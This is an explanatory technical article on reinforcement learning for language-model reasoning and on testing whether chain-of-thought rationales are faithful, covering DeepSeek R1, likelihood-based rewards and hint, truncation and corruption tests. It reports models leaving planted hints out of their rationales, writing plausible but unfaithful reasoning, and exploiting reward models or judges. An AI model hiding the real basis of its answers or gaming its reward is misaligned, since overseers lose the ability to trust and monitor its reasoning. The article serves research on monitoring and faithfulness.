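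DeepSeek did the rewriting mainly for commercial reasons. Users found responses more intuitive when the reasoning read like a person's thoughts, so R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust" and attributes it to the company's engineering, not to human-like intelligence. DeepSeek deliberately made the rationales more plausible, but this gives readers no better evidence of how the model reached its answers.

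Stage 3 was self-training on a large scale. DeepSeek sampled several responses per question from the stage 2 model and kept about 600,000 correct ones, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. As in STaR, fine-tuning then started again from the base model.

Guo and colleagues argue in the supplement that human responses can hold a model back because they often leave out reflection and checking. The table doesn't test this claim. The stage 1 model scored lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, but it had received no reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small amount of data. A fair test would apply the same reinforcement learning to a model trained to imitate human solutions and to one without that training.

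During stage 2, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the rationale that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward stopped language mixing, left maths accuracy about the same and slightly lowered programming accuracy. This is a simple example of a reward computed on the rationale itself. A later section covers such rewards.

For general requests, such as writing a poem, the reward had to come from trained models because no rule can check the response. DeepSeek used this reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in stage 4. In a longer run, the reward model's scores kept rising while results on programming contests fell.

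### When every sample is wrong

If the samples for a question are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO implementations need a rule to avoid dividing by it. With 16 samples per question, a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time will have no correct samples 85% of the time.

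*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO) gets round this by revealing more of a reference solution each time the model fails. It divides the solution into N equal parts and goes through the training questions N + 1 times:

1. On the first pass, the model tries every question without help.
2. If all its attempts at a question fail, the next pass reveals one more part of the solution. If any attempt succeeds, the next pass reveals one part fewer.
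3. On later passes, the model first tries each question without help, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses these attempts.
4. If the question has a hint, the model then sees the revealed parts, an earlier attempt and its score, and writes a new solution.
5. A program keeps the new solution only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt. Training then makes this solution more probable after the original question, with the hint removed.

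The model never trains on the words of the reference solution. Because the training example doesn't include the hint, the model doesn't learn to rely on one.

With four unaided attempts per pass, help tends to decrease once the success rate is above 16%, because at that rate all four attempts fail half the time. The pen question has a success rate of 30%, so all four attempts would fail only 24% of the time, and it would seldom have a hint.

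The paper's first test of this was a simulation with easy and hard problems, in which some reference solutions contained errors. After three passes, GRPO solved 99.1% of new easy problems and none of the hard ones, while RGPO solved 99.5% of the hard ones. Imitating the flawed reference solutions alongside reinforcement learning gave only 12.8%. RGPO kept an average of only 7.4 hinted solutions per run, which were enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems. That may be less true of real questions.

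The gains with real models were smaller. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.1% on four maths tests before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. The best earlier method that also used hints reached 21.8%. Most of RGPO's advantage came from two of the tests. It scored 55.2% on MATH-500, against 44.0% for GRPO, but only 5.1% on the AIME, against 4.3% for GRPO. The model still failed most of the hardest problems, which were the main reason for giving hints.

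RGPO also checks only answers, so it can keep solutions that contain mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the model counts the edges of a box after its corners are cut off. It reaches the right answer, 36, but writes that a box has two pairs of identical faces, when it has three. The mistake didn't affect the answer, so the solution received full marks.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

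Many questions have a reference answer that a program cannot easily compare with the model's. The answer may be a proof, or it may have several correct forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6. A developer can use a second model as a judge, but the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Alternatively, the developer can let the model write a rationale, add the reference answer after it, and compute the probability the model assigns to that answer. Computing this probability takes one pass over the text, and the model doesn't need to write its own answer.

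Quiet-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR, is an early case that used ordinary text instead of questions. The model wrote short rationales at each point in the text. The reward was how much a rationale raised the log-probability of the next words, compared with other rationales written at the same point.

Later methods use a question x, a rationale z and a reference answer y_ref with T tokens. They differ mainly in how they turn the answer's probability into a reward:

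| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p(y_ref ∣ x, z) |
| Average probability (RLPR) | (1 / T) · Σ_t p(token t of y_ref ∣ x, z, earlier tokens) |
| Log-probability | ln p(y_ref ∣ x, z) |
| JEPO | ln[(1 / G) · Σ_i p(y_ref ∣ x, z_i)], one value for the whole group |

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, stays closest to the ordinary task reward. Suppose that after a certain rationale the model gives the reference answer 60% of the time. Sampling an answer and checking it gives a reward of 1 or 0 that averages 0.6. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6 every time, so the average is the same with less noise. The two averages are exactly equal only if there is one correct way to write the answer. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 59.8% before training, 65.9% after training with a model that checked answers, and 67.2% after training with VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues trained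 only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that a single unexpected token has too much effect on the probability of a whole answer. In their example, one rationale gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The first token's probability might differ only because the model prefers a synonym. The product of the probabilities is five times as high for the second rationale (0.0315 compared with 0.0063), but the average rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

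RLPR also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any rationale, so that useless reasoning doesn't get a high reward when the answer is easy. It skips questions whose samples all get similar rewards, since the model would learn little from them. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% over seven tests after training with RLPR, compared with 52.6% with rule-based checking and 49.4% with VeriFree. Yu and colleagues ran the VeriFree training themselves.

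The logarithm matters most when the reference answer is very unlikely. If a better rationale raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability reward rises by 0.009, the same as if it had risen from 0.5 to 0.509. The log-probability reward rises by ln 10, or 2.3, in the first case and by 0.018 in the second.

Long answers are always improbable. If a proof has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole proof has a probability below 10^−48. A rationale that raised each token's probability to 0.81 would leave the probability reward near zero but increase the log-probability reward by 6.2.

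The logarithm has a drawback, which Zhou and colleagues point out. Both the probability and the log-probability depend on the model's parameters in two ways, through the rationale and through the answer that follows it. For the log-probability, the gradient is

E[ln p(y_ref | x, z) · ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y_ref | x, z)]

The first term is a policy gradient for the rationale. The second trains the model to imitate the reference answer, with full weight however bad the rationale is. Even after the rationale "6 × 2 = 12", training would make the model more likely to answer $4. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the second term by the probability of the reference answer, so the term has almost no effect after a rationale that leads to a different answer.

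*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, which averages the reference answer's probability over a group of rationales before taking the logarithm. As the group grows, the result approaches log p(y_ref | x), the quantity that Phan and colleagues maximise. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower value, by Jensen's inequality. If one rationale gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average of the logarithms is −3.5, while the logarithm of the average is −0.8.

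JEPO calculates each rationale's advantage by subtracting the value the group would have without that rationale from the group's actual value. In this example, the good rationale gets +6.1 and the bad one −0.7. With log-probability rewards and a leave-one-out baseline, they would get +6.8 and −6.8. JEPO therefore penalises a failed attempt much less than that method does when another attempt in the group has succeeded.

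### The rewards compared on short answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two small models, Llama 3B and Qwen 3B. The results below are for Llama on MATH, with 32 rationales per question. The model answered either by always choosing the most probable token (greedy) or by sampling. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

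| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 |
| Imitation of answers, no rationales | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 |
| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |

The reward was 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

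Greedy accuracy was nearly the same for all the rewards, though each had only two runs. Sampled accuracy differed much more. It was 6.7 points lower with the log-probability reward than with the reward for correct answers, and about 13 points lower when a Qwen model the size of the Llama model was trained on DeepScaleR, a larger set of maths problems.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this to how the rewards handle uncertainty. Suppose some questions look alike to the model, but the answer is 4 in 60% of cases and 12 in the rest. The log-probability reward is highest when the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 12 a probability of 0.4. Sampled answers are then right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The probability reward is highest when the model always answers 4, which is right 60% of the time. If the models instead always give their most likely answer (greedy decoding), both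 answer 4 and are equally accurate.

The better reward depends on how people will use the model. The choice hardly matters if they want a single best answer. The accuracy of sampled answers matters more if they take a majority vote over many samples, though a vote can also recover the most probable answer. The log-probability reward is better when a developer wants the model's probabilities to reflect its uncertainty, because it seldom leaves the model confident in a wrong answer.

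JEPO and the simpler log-probability reward did not differ clearly in accuracy with greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile in their tests.

### Why rationales shrink on long answers

The rewards gave very different results on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models on about 50,000 proofs, with four rationales per question. The results for Llama are below. The lengths include about five formatting tokens, so a length of 9 means almost no reasoning remains.

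| Training on proofs | Rationale length (tokens) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 474.0 | 3.62 |
| Imitation of proofs, no rationales | 5.0 | 3.04 |
| Probability | 469.6 | 3.62 |
| Average probability | 9.1 | 3.05 |
| Log-probability | 9.1 | 3.04 |
| JEPO | 34.1 | 3.04 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, because the probability of a whole proof is practically zero. The log-probability reward improved the model only as much as imitation did, and by then the model had stopped writing rationales, so it had in effect become a model trained to imitate proofs. The same happened with Qwen, and with both models on a set of general instructions.

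Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain well how the rationales start to shrink. Before training, they had each model write 1,000 rationales for each of 100 problems. Among rationales for the same problem, shorter ones tended to make the reference answer more probable. Training compares rationales within each problem, so it favours shorter ones from the beginning. On MATH, rationales also shortened at first, but then grew back.

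The reason the rationales don't grow back on proofs is less clear. One possible explanation was that the models were not used to giving a proof after a rationale, so the imitation term overwhelmed the policy gradient. To test this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained Llama to produce the reference proofs after its own rationales, without training the rationales. Rationale lengths then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of collapsing, but perplexity still only matched that of imitation.

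Another idea is that long rationales take longer to learn from, because a single reward is spread over more tokens. If so, keeping the rationales long should eventually help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalizing the model for short rationales and for moving away from the original model. Both penalties kept the rationales longer but made the reference answers less probable.

They also suggest, but did not test, that a model may do the necessary reasoning internally while it writes a long answer but has no room to do so in a short one. A simpler possibility is that a proof already consists of written reasoning, so a separate rationale adds less.

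Tang and colleagues got a different result with JEPO, which eventually did better than imitation on long proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the JEPO run was about ten times as long, with larger batches and smaller updates. The collapse may therefore be a stage that longer training can overcome, though this would take much more compute than reinforcement learning on short answers.

Both studies measured success on proofs by the probability the model assigned to the reference proof, not by whether the model's own proofs were correct. As with imitation, a valid proof in different words is not rewarded for being valid, and a rationale can increase its reward by helping the model predict the reference proof's wording.

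## Testing whether a rationale is plausible and whether it is faithful

The training methods described so far mostly reward answers, so a developer who wants to rely on the rationales has to test them separately. Readers can judge whether a rationale is plausible. Researchers test whether it is faithful by changing the rationale or the question and seeing how the model responds. Each test can rule out one way of being unfaithful, but none can prove that a rationale is faithful.

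### What accuracy, similarity and ratings leave out

Accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness because, like the task reward, it depends only on the answer. Similarity to a reference explanation doesn't measure it either, because the reference describes how a person solved the problem. On the pen question, a model that multiplied 6 by 2 and wrote that down would score badly, while one that recalled $4 and repeated the person's explanation would score perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided answers to test faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

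Human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since readers who already understood the model's computation wouldn't need an explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in the input when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with meaningful words highlighted, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

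In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what people's preferences capture. They took 1,447 questions that called for reasoning from two public collections in which people had chosen the better of two model responses. Three language models scored the responses on 12 qualities, and the three lead authors scored a sample. They then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from these scores.

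This gave eight lists of the five most influential qualities, one for each combination of score source and collection. Correctness was on all eight lists, completeness on seven and plausibility on five. Faithfulness was on only one, and the scores for that list came from a language model that had access to the text but not to the computation behind it. The study covered mainly maths and logic, and the authors did not measure how well their own ratings agreed.

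Ratings are a reasonable test of plausibility. They can also test soundness if the raters check each step. Li and colleagues recommend scoring each quality separately, because a single overall preference mixes them.

### Cutting the rationale short

If a model gives the same answer after reading only the start of its rationale, it probably didn't need the rest. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut rationales after each sentence, had the model answer from what was left, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave with the full rationale. They used a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

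The model didn't rely on its rationales most on the questions where they improved accuracy most. On a set of logic questions, writing a rationale raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model relied on its rationales more there than on any other set except algebra. Measuring the gain in accuracy therefore can't replace testing how much the model relies on its rationales.

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues measure these with causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let the rationale have T tokens, and let p_k be the probability of the model's own answer y when it has the question and only the first k tokens:

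p_k = p(y | x, z_1, …, z_k)

CIR = (1 / T) · Σ_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities. It compares each one with their average, m:

JS(a, b) = ½ · KL(a ‖ m) + ½ · KL(b ‖ m), where m = (a + b) / 2

KL(a ‖ m) = a · ln(a / m) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − m))

JS is zero when the two probabilities are equal and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which make every score 1.44 times as large, so scores are comparable only if they use the same base.

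Suppose we cut a rationale for the pen question at four evenly spaced points, with the last at the end so that the rationale stays whole. The table compares a model that needs the rationale with one that gives $4 a probability close to 1 from the start.

| | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | Whole | Average (CIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $4, rationale needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
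| JS | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Probability of $4, rationale not needed | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| JS | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |

At the first cut in the upper example, m is 0.5. Both KL terms equal 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.368, so their average is also 0.368.

A low score means that the model didn't need the written steps to reach its answer, which leaves little reason to assume they describe how it did so. The rationale may still be accurate, because the model may have done the same division internally before writing it down. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful.

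Checking also lowers the score. If the model in the upper example doubled the length of its reasoning by checking its work, and the probability stayed at 0.9, CIR would fall from 0.21 to 0.10, even though the model would have relied on the first half just as much. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies a similar rule to single rationales. Its filler test counts everything after a certain step as unfaithful if replacing it leaves the answer unchanged, so it treats honest checking as unfaithful.

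A high CIR doesn't show that the steps are sound. A model that depends on writing "6 − 2 = 4" to reach its answer would score high whether or not subtraction was the right step.

### Corrupting a step

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the rationale to include a mistake, then had the original model continue from there and answer. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

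Adding mistakes to a rationale can detect reliance that cutting it short misses. Lanham and colleagues gave each test a score that is zero if the answer never changes and rises as it changes more often. The score was higher for mistakes than for cuts on all eight question sets. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it was 0.21 for mistakes and 0.12 for cuts. The model often gave the same answer without the rest of its rationale, but a mistake in the text could still change that answer.

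An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the rationale, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in later steps. A developer has to read the continuation to find out which. The inserted mistake may also be unconvincing. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible, so up to 20% may not have been.

### The filler control

Cutting a rationale removes content but also disrupts the format in which the model normally answers, so a changed decision doesn't necessarily show that the model depended on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested Qwen3-8B on deciding when an assistant should speak in a group conversation. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time. Cutting its rationales in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while using neutral filler of the same length instead changed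 40.3%.

Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, so disturbing the reasoning in any way pushed the model back towards its default. The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half mattered, and it is less than half the effect that the cutting test alone suggests.

CIR can include the same control by measuring the answer's probability after filler as well as after the real text. If filler raises the probability just as much, the model depends on having some text before the answer but not on its content. The filler should look reasonably natural. When Lanham and colleagues replaced rationales with strings of dots, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, perhaps because the model was not used to such text.

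Lanham and colleagues also used the dots to test whether a longer text helps simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. Dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of rationales. In another test, they had a model reword the rationales, in case the choice of words carried information that readers couldn't see. Accuracy stayed about the same. Both results are for a 2023 model, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on a newer one.

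Mendi and Bent found that probability-based measures can fail when the answer is a simple choice. In their task, the probability of the decision stayed close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so their measure showed no contribution from any step. CIR could have the same problem, which is a good reason to also count how often the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

A model may depend on its rationale and still leave out something else that affected the answer. The hint test checks for this by adding a known influence to the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

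1. Record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. Choose a different option at random and add a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge model decide whether each rationale mentions the hint. If not, the test counts the rationale as unfaithful.

One less obvious hint is a black square that marks the right option in each worked example and the hinted option in the final question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that three reasoning models mentioned this cue in 17% to 35% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The best of the other models mentioned it in only 3%.

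The score also depends on what the judge counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 rationales, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. A search for 38 text patterns counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to catch what the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

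The gap was widest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the panel method counted 97.3% as faithful and Claude 53.9%. A rationale can mention that opinion and then justify the answer on other grounds, which satisfies one definition but not the other. The two methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgements.

Which text the judge reads also matters. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a keyword search on outputs from the same models and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A judge who read only the answers would usually not learn about the hint.

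Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short explanation leaves things out. They took rationales that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the model had depended on some of those rationales. However, they did not use filler of the same length, so part of the effect may come from the disrupted format.

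They also sampled up to 128 rationales per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this chance was close to 0.9 for one model. They take this as a sign that the omissions were mostly due to brevity. But if each rationale had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16). A user normally reads only one rationale, which would then have an 87% chance of leaving out the hint.

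The hint test also misses cases where the hint changes how the model reaches its answer but not the answer itself. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the model gave the hinted answer on 37 of 100 questions even without the hint. The standard procedure would have discarded these questions, but adding the hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer.

A judge that flags every rationale would find every influence but be useless. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, therefore multiply the share of real influences that the judge detects by the share of unaffected cases that it correctly leaves alone. A judge that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that detects 90% of real influences and leaves alone 60% of unaffected cases scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. They also ignore hints that change fewer than 5% of outputs, since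 these provide too few cases to judge.

### Asking a second model to recover the answer

A rationale can also be too vague for anyone to check. Sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the second measure from Yu and colleagues, tests for this with another model, called the verifier. A program first deletes the answer from the rationale z wherever it appears word for word, leaving z′. The verifier then works out the answer twice, once from the question and z′ together and once from z′ alone:

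SR = 1 if ŷ(x, z′) = ŷ(z′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the verifier's answer. The verifier is prompted to follow the rationale exactly, use no outside knowledge and reply "no answer found" if it can't answer. The score for a task is the average over its questions. Taken literally, the formula also gives 1 if the verifier replies "no answer found" both times, so a developer should score that case as 0.

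For the pen question, "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4" becomes "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 =", and the verifier can still get 4 from it. A rationale such as "Find the number of lots and multiply by the price" would probably score 0, because it contains no numbers and the verifier doesn't see the question.

Deleting exact matches doesn't remove every leak, since the words "four dollars" would remain and give the answer away. A rationale can also repeat the question, which lets the verifier solve the problem itself despite its instructions. Yu and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question. The choice of verifier mattered less in their tests, since scores from two OpenAI models had a correlation above 0.95.

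SR measures only whether the text points to one answer. A text can score well without including every necessary step, and the score doesn't show whether the original model used the text. The table gives the scores we expect for four versions of the pen example.

| What the model did | What it wrote | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, then multiplied, and needed to write the steps | 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | high | 1 |
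| Recalled $4 | 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | near 0 | 1 |
| Subtracted 2 from 6, and needed to write the step | 6 − 2 = 4 | high | 1 |
| Recalled $4 | Find the number of lots and multiply by the price | near 0 | 0 |

CIR distinguishes the two rationales with identical text, which no reader could do. But neither measure distinguishes the sound division from the subtraction that happened to give the right answer, so someone still has to check the steps.

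### Different meanings of "faithful"

Papers use the word "faithful" for the results of all these tests, and some also use it for soundness, meaning that a rationale's steps agree with a reference solution. Li and colleagues count a rationale as faithful if either the model's computation or the evidence provided supports it, so their definition covers two properties.

"Sufficiency" also has two meanings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a rationale sufficient if it leaves little doubt about the answer, and complete if the question adds little information about the answer once the rationale is known. SR tests what that paper calls completeness.

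The measures can also disagree. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the rationale changed Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, which suggests that Qwen3-8B relied less on its rationales. The paper concludes that the blocking measure is biased and that a gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, is better. Both results could also be right, since a model can mention a hint in a rationale it doesn't need to reach its answer.

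### A test procedure

A developer who has just trained a model can combine the tests as follows:

1. Set aside questions that were not used in training, and run every test on the model from before training as well. If possible, test several training runs. Mendi and Bent trained the same model three times with the same reward, and their filler-controlled estimate of dependence ranged from −7 to +11 percentage points.
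2. Have readers rate how convincing the rationales are and, separately, mark any wrong steps. This measures plausibility and soundness.
3. Cut each rationale at about ten evenly spaced points. Calculate CIR and count how many answers change.
4. Repeat the measurements with filler of the same length. Attribute to the content only the effect that filler doesn't reproduce.
5. Insert a mistake into one step. Where the answer stays the same, read the continuation to see whether the model corrected the mistake.
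6. Plant at least two kinds of hint. Report how many answers switched, how many rationales mentioned the hint, and how many gave it as a reason. Check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, since Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels only 80% of the time.
7. Calculate SR after removing the answer and any restatement of the question.
8. Report the results separately for each task. Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks for the same model, so an average can hide a task on which the rationales have almost no effect on the answers.

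## What rewarding correct answers does to faithfulness

A reward for correct answers doesn't directly favour faithful rationales, but it could favour them indirectly if a model has to use its written steps to get the answers right. Researchers have tested how faithful rationales are before and after reinforcement learning, and have found improvement, decline and no change, depending on the test, the task and the starting model.

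### Why the reward is indifferent

The argument has three steps:

1. The reward depends only on the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, express this by treating each token as an action. An outcome reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response.
2. Two outputs with the same answer therefore receive the same reward, whatever their rationales say.
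3. Training on this reward favours one output over another only if their rewards differ. Nothing in the objective favours a faithful rationale over an unfaithful one with the same answer.

The last step can be calculated exactly using the optimum from the section on preference pairs. When β is 0.5, that optimum multiplies the probability of each correct output by e², or about 7.39, then divides all the outputs' probabilities by their new total.

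| Rationale | Probability before | Times multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.76, but one-third of the correct outputs still use the lucky subtraction. GRPO can shift this ratio, but only towards whichever rationale the model already writes more often when it reaches the correct answer, whether or not that rationale is sound or faithful.

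Real models also reach many right answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check correct solutions from several models and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them.

A careful reader could at least spot the subtraction, but unfaithfulness can also be invisible in the text, as with the model that recalls $4 and then writes out the division. The optimum specifies the probability of each text, but not how the model arrives at it.

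The argument shows only that the objective is indifferent. It doesn't show that training makes rationales less faithful.

### Why flawed rules tend to lose

The main reply is that models train on many questions, and a flawed rule that works on one usually fails on others. Suppose three pens cost $2, and the training set asks for the price of 6, 9, 12 and 15 pens. Dividing the number of pens by three and doubling the result is always right. Subtracting 2 from the number of pens is right only for six pens, since for nine it gives $7 instead of $6. Multiplying the number of pens by 2 is always wrong.

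For simplicity, assume the model picks one rule and uses it for all four questions. Division then earns an average reward of 1, subtraction 0.25 and multiplication 0. With β at 0.5, the optimum gives division a probability of 0.63, subtraction 0.07 and multiplication 0.30. Division is now nine times as likely as subtraction, up from twice as likely when the model trained only on the six-pen question. A real model could use a different rule for each question, but it uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning to divide for nine pens probably makes division more likely for six as well.

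Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this reply into a theorem about GRPO. Let c be the share of sound rationales, a the chance that a sound rationale reaches the right answer, and b the chance that a flawed one does. They assume that a is greater than b and that each group of samples is large. The average advantages are then

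- Sound rationales: (1 − c) · (a − b) / σ
- Flawed rationales: −c · (a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound rationales have a positive average and flawed ones a negative average, so training makes sound rationales more common.

On the six-pen question, c is 0.2, a is 1 and b is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. Sound rationales have an average advantage of +1.53 and flawed ones −0.38. The flawed average includes the lucky subtraction, which also has an advantage of +1.53. Once the model stops answering 12, every remaining rationale reaches $4, so a and b are both 1 and training on this question no longer favours sound rationales. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between a and b to widen during training, but here it closes, so any gap that remains must come from other questions.

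They also acknowledge that a may not exceed b. A model's biases may happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce those biases.

Their experiments support the theorem for hard maths. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning, and had a checking model judge both the reasoning and the answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model was more likely to produce at least one fully sound solution, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up, often through flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on easier problems and vanished on a set with many physics questions.

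In one training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. Yet after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial share of its solutions still had flaws. In *FAPO*, solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning were likewise most common early in training and became much rarer, but never disappeared.

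*FaithRL* (2026) found no such improvement. It measured the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supported. The paper calls this faithfulness, though it is closer to soundness as defined here. The share was 51.4% before training, and standard GRPO did not meaningfully raise it.

The reply also depends on how often the flawed rule fails in the training data. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that looks at a picture, writes a rationale and rates the picture's quality. They rewarded the model for ratings close to people's average rating. To each prompt they added a sentence saying that the picture came from a good or a bad source, and this sentence agreed with people's ratings for about 90% of the training pictures.

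The rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order. It was 0.881 when the added sentences agreed with people's ratings and −0.027 when they were reversed. A control model trained with randomly assigned sentences scored about 0.82 in both cases. The cue didn't have to mention quality, because the model also learned to use the length of the prompt when better pictures came with more repetitions of an irrelevant sentence. Both cues were wrong for about one training picture in ten, too seldom to stop the model from relying on them.

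### When a model needs the written steps

Another version of the reply, which bears more directly on faithfulness, is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so rewarding right answers also rewards using the written steps.

Models seem to rely more on their rationales when a task is hard for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took rationales that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

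| Question set | Original accuracy | Continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mistakes were changed numbers or operations on GSM8K and mostly false statements on the other two sets, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the same kind of numerical mistake led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic problems. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the program sometimes marked right answers as wrong. When people checked a random sample, the three rates were 0%, 15% and 24%, so the order didn't change.

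Jia and Mu note that their test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

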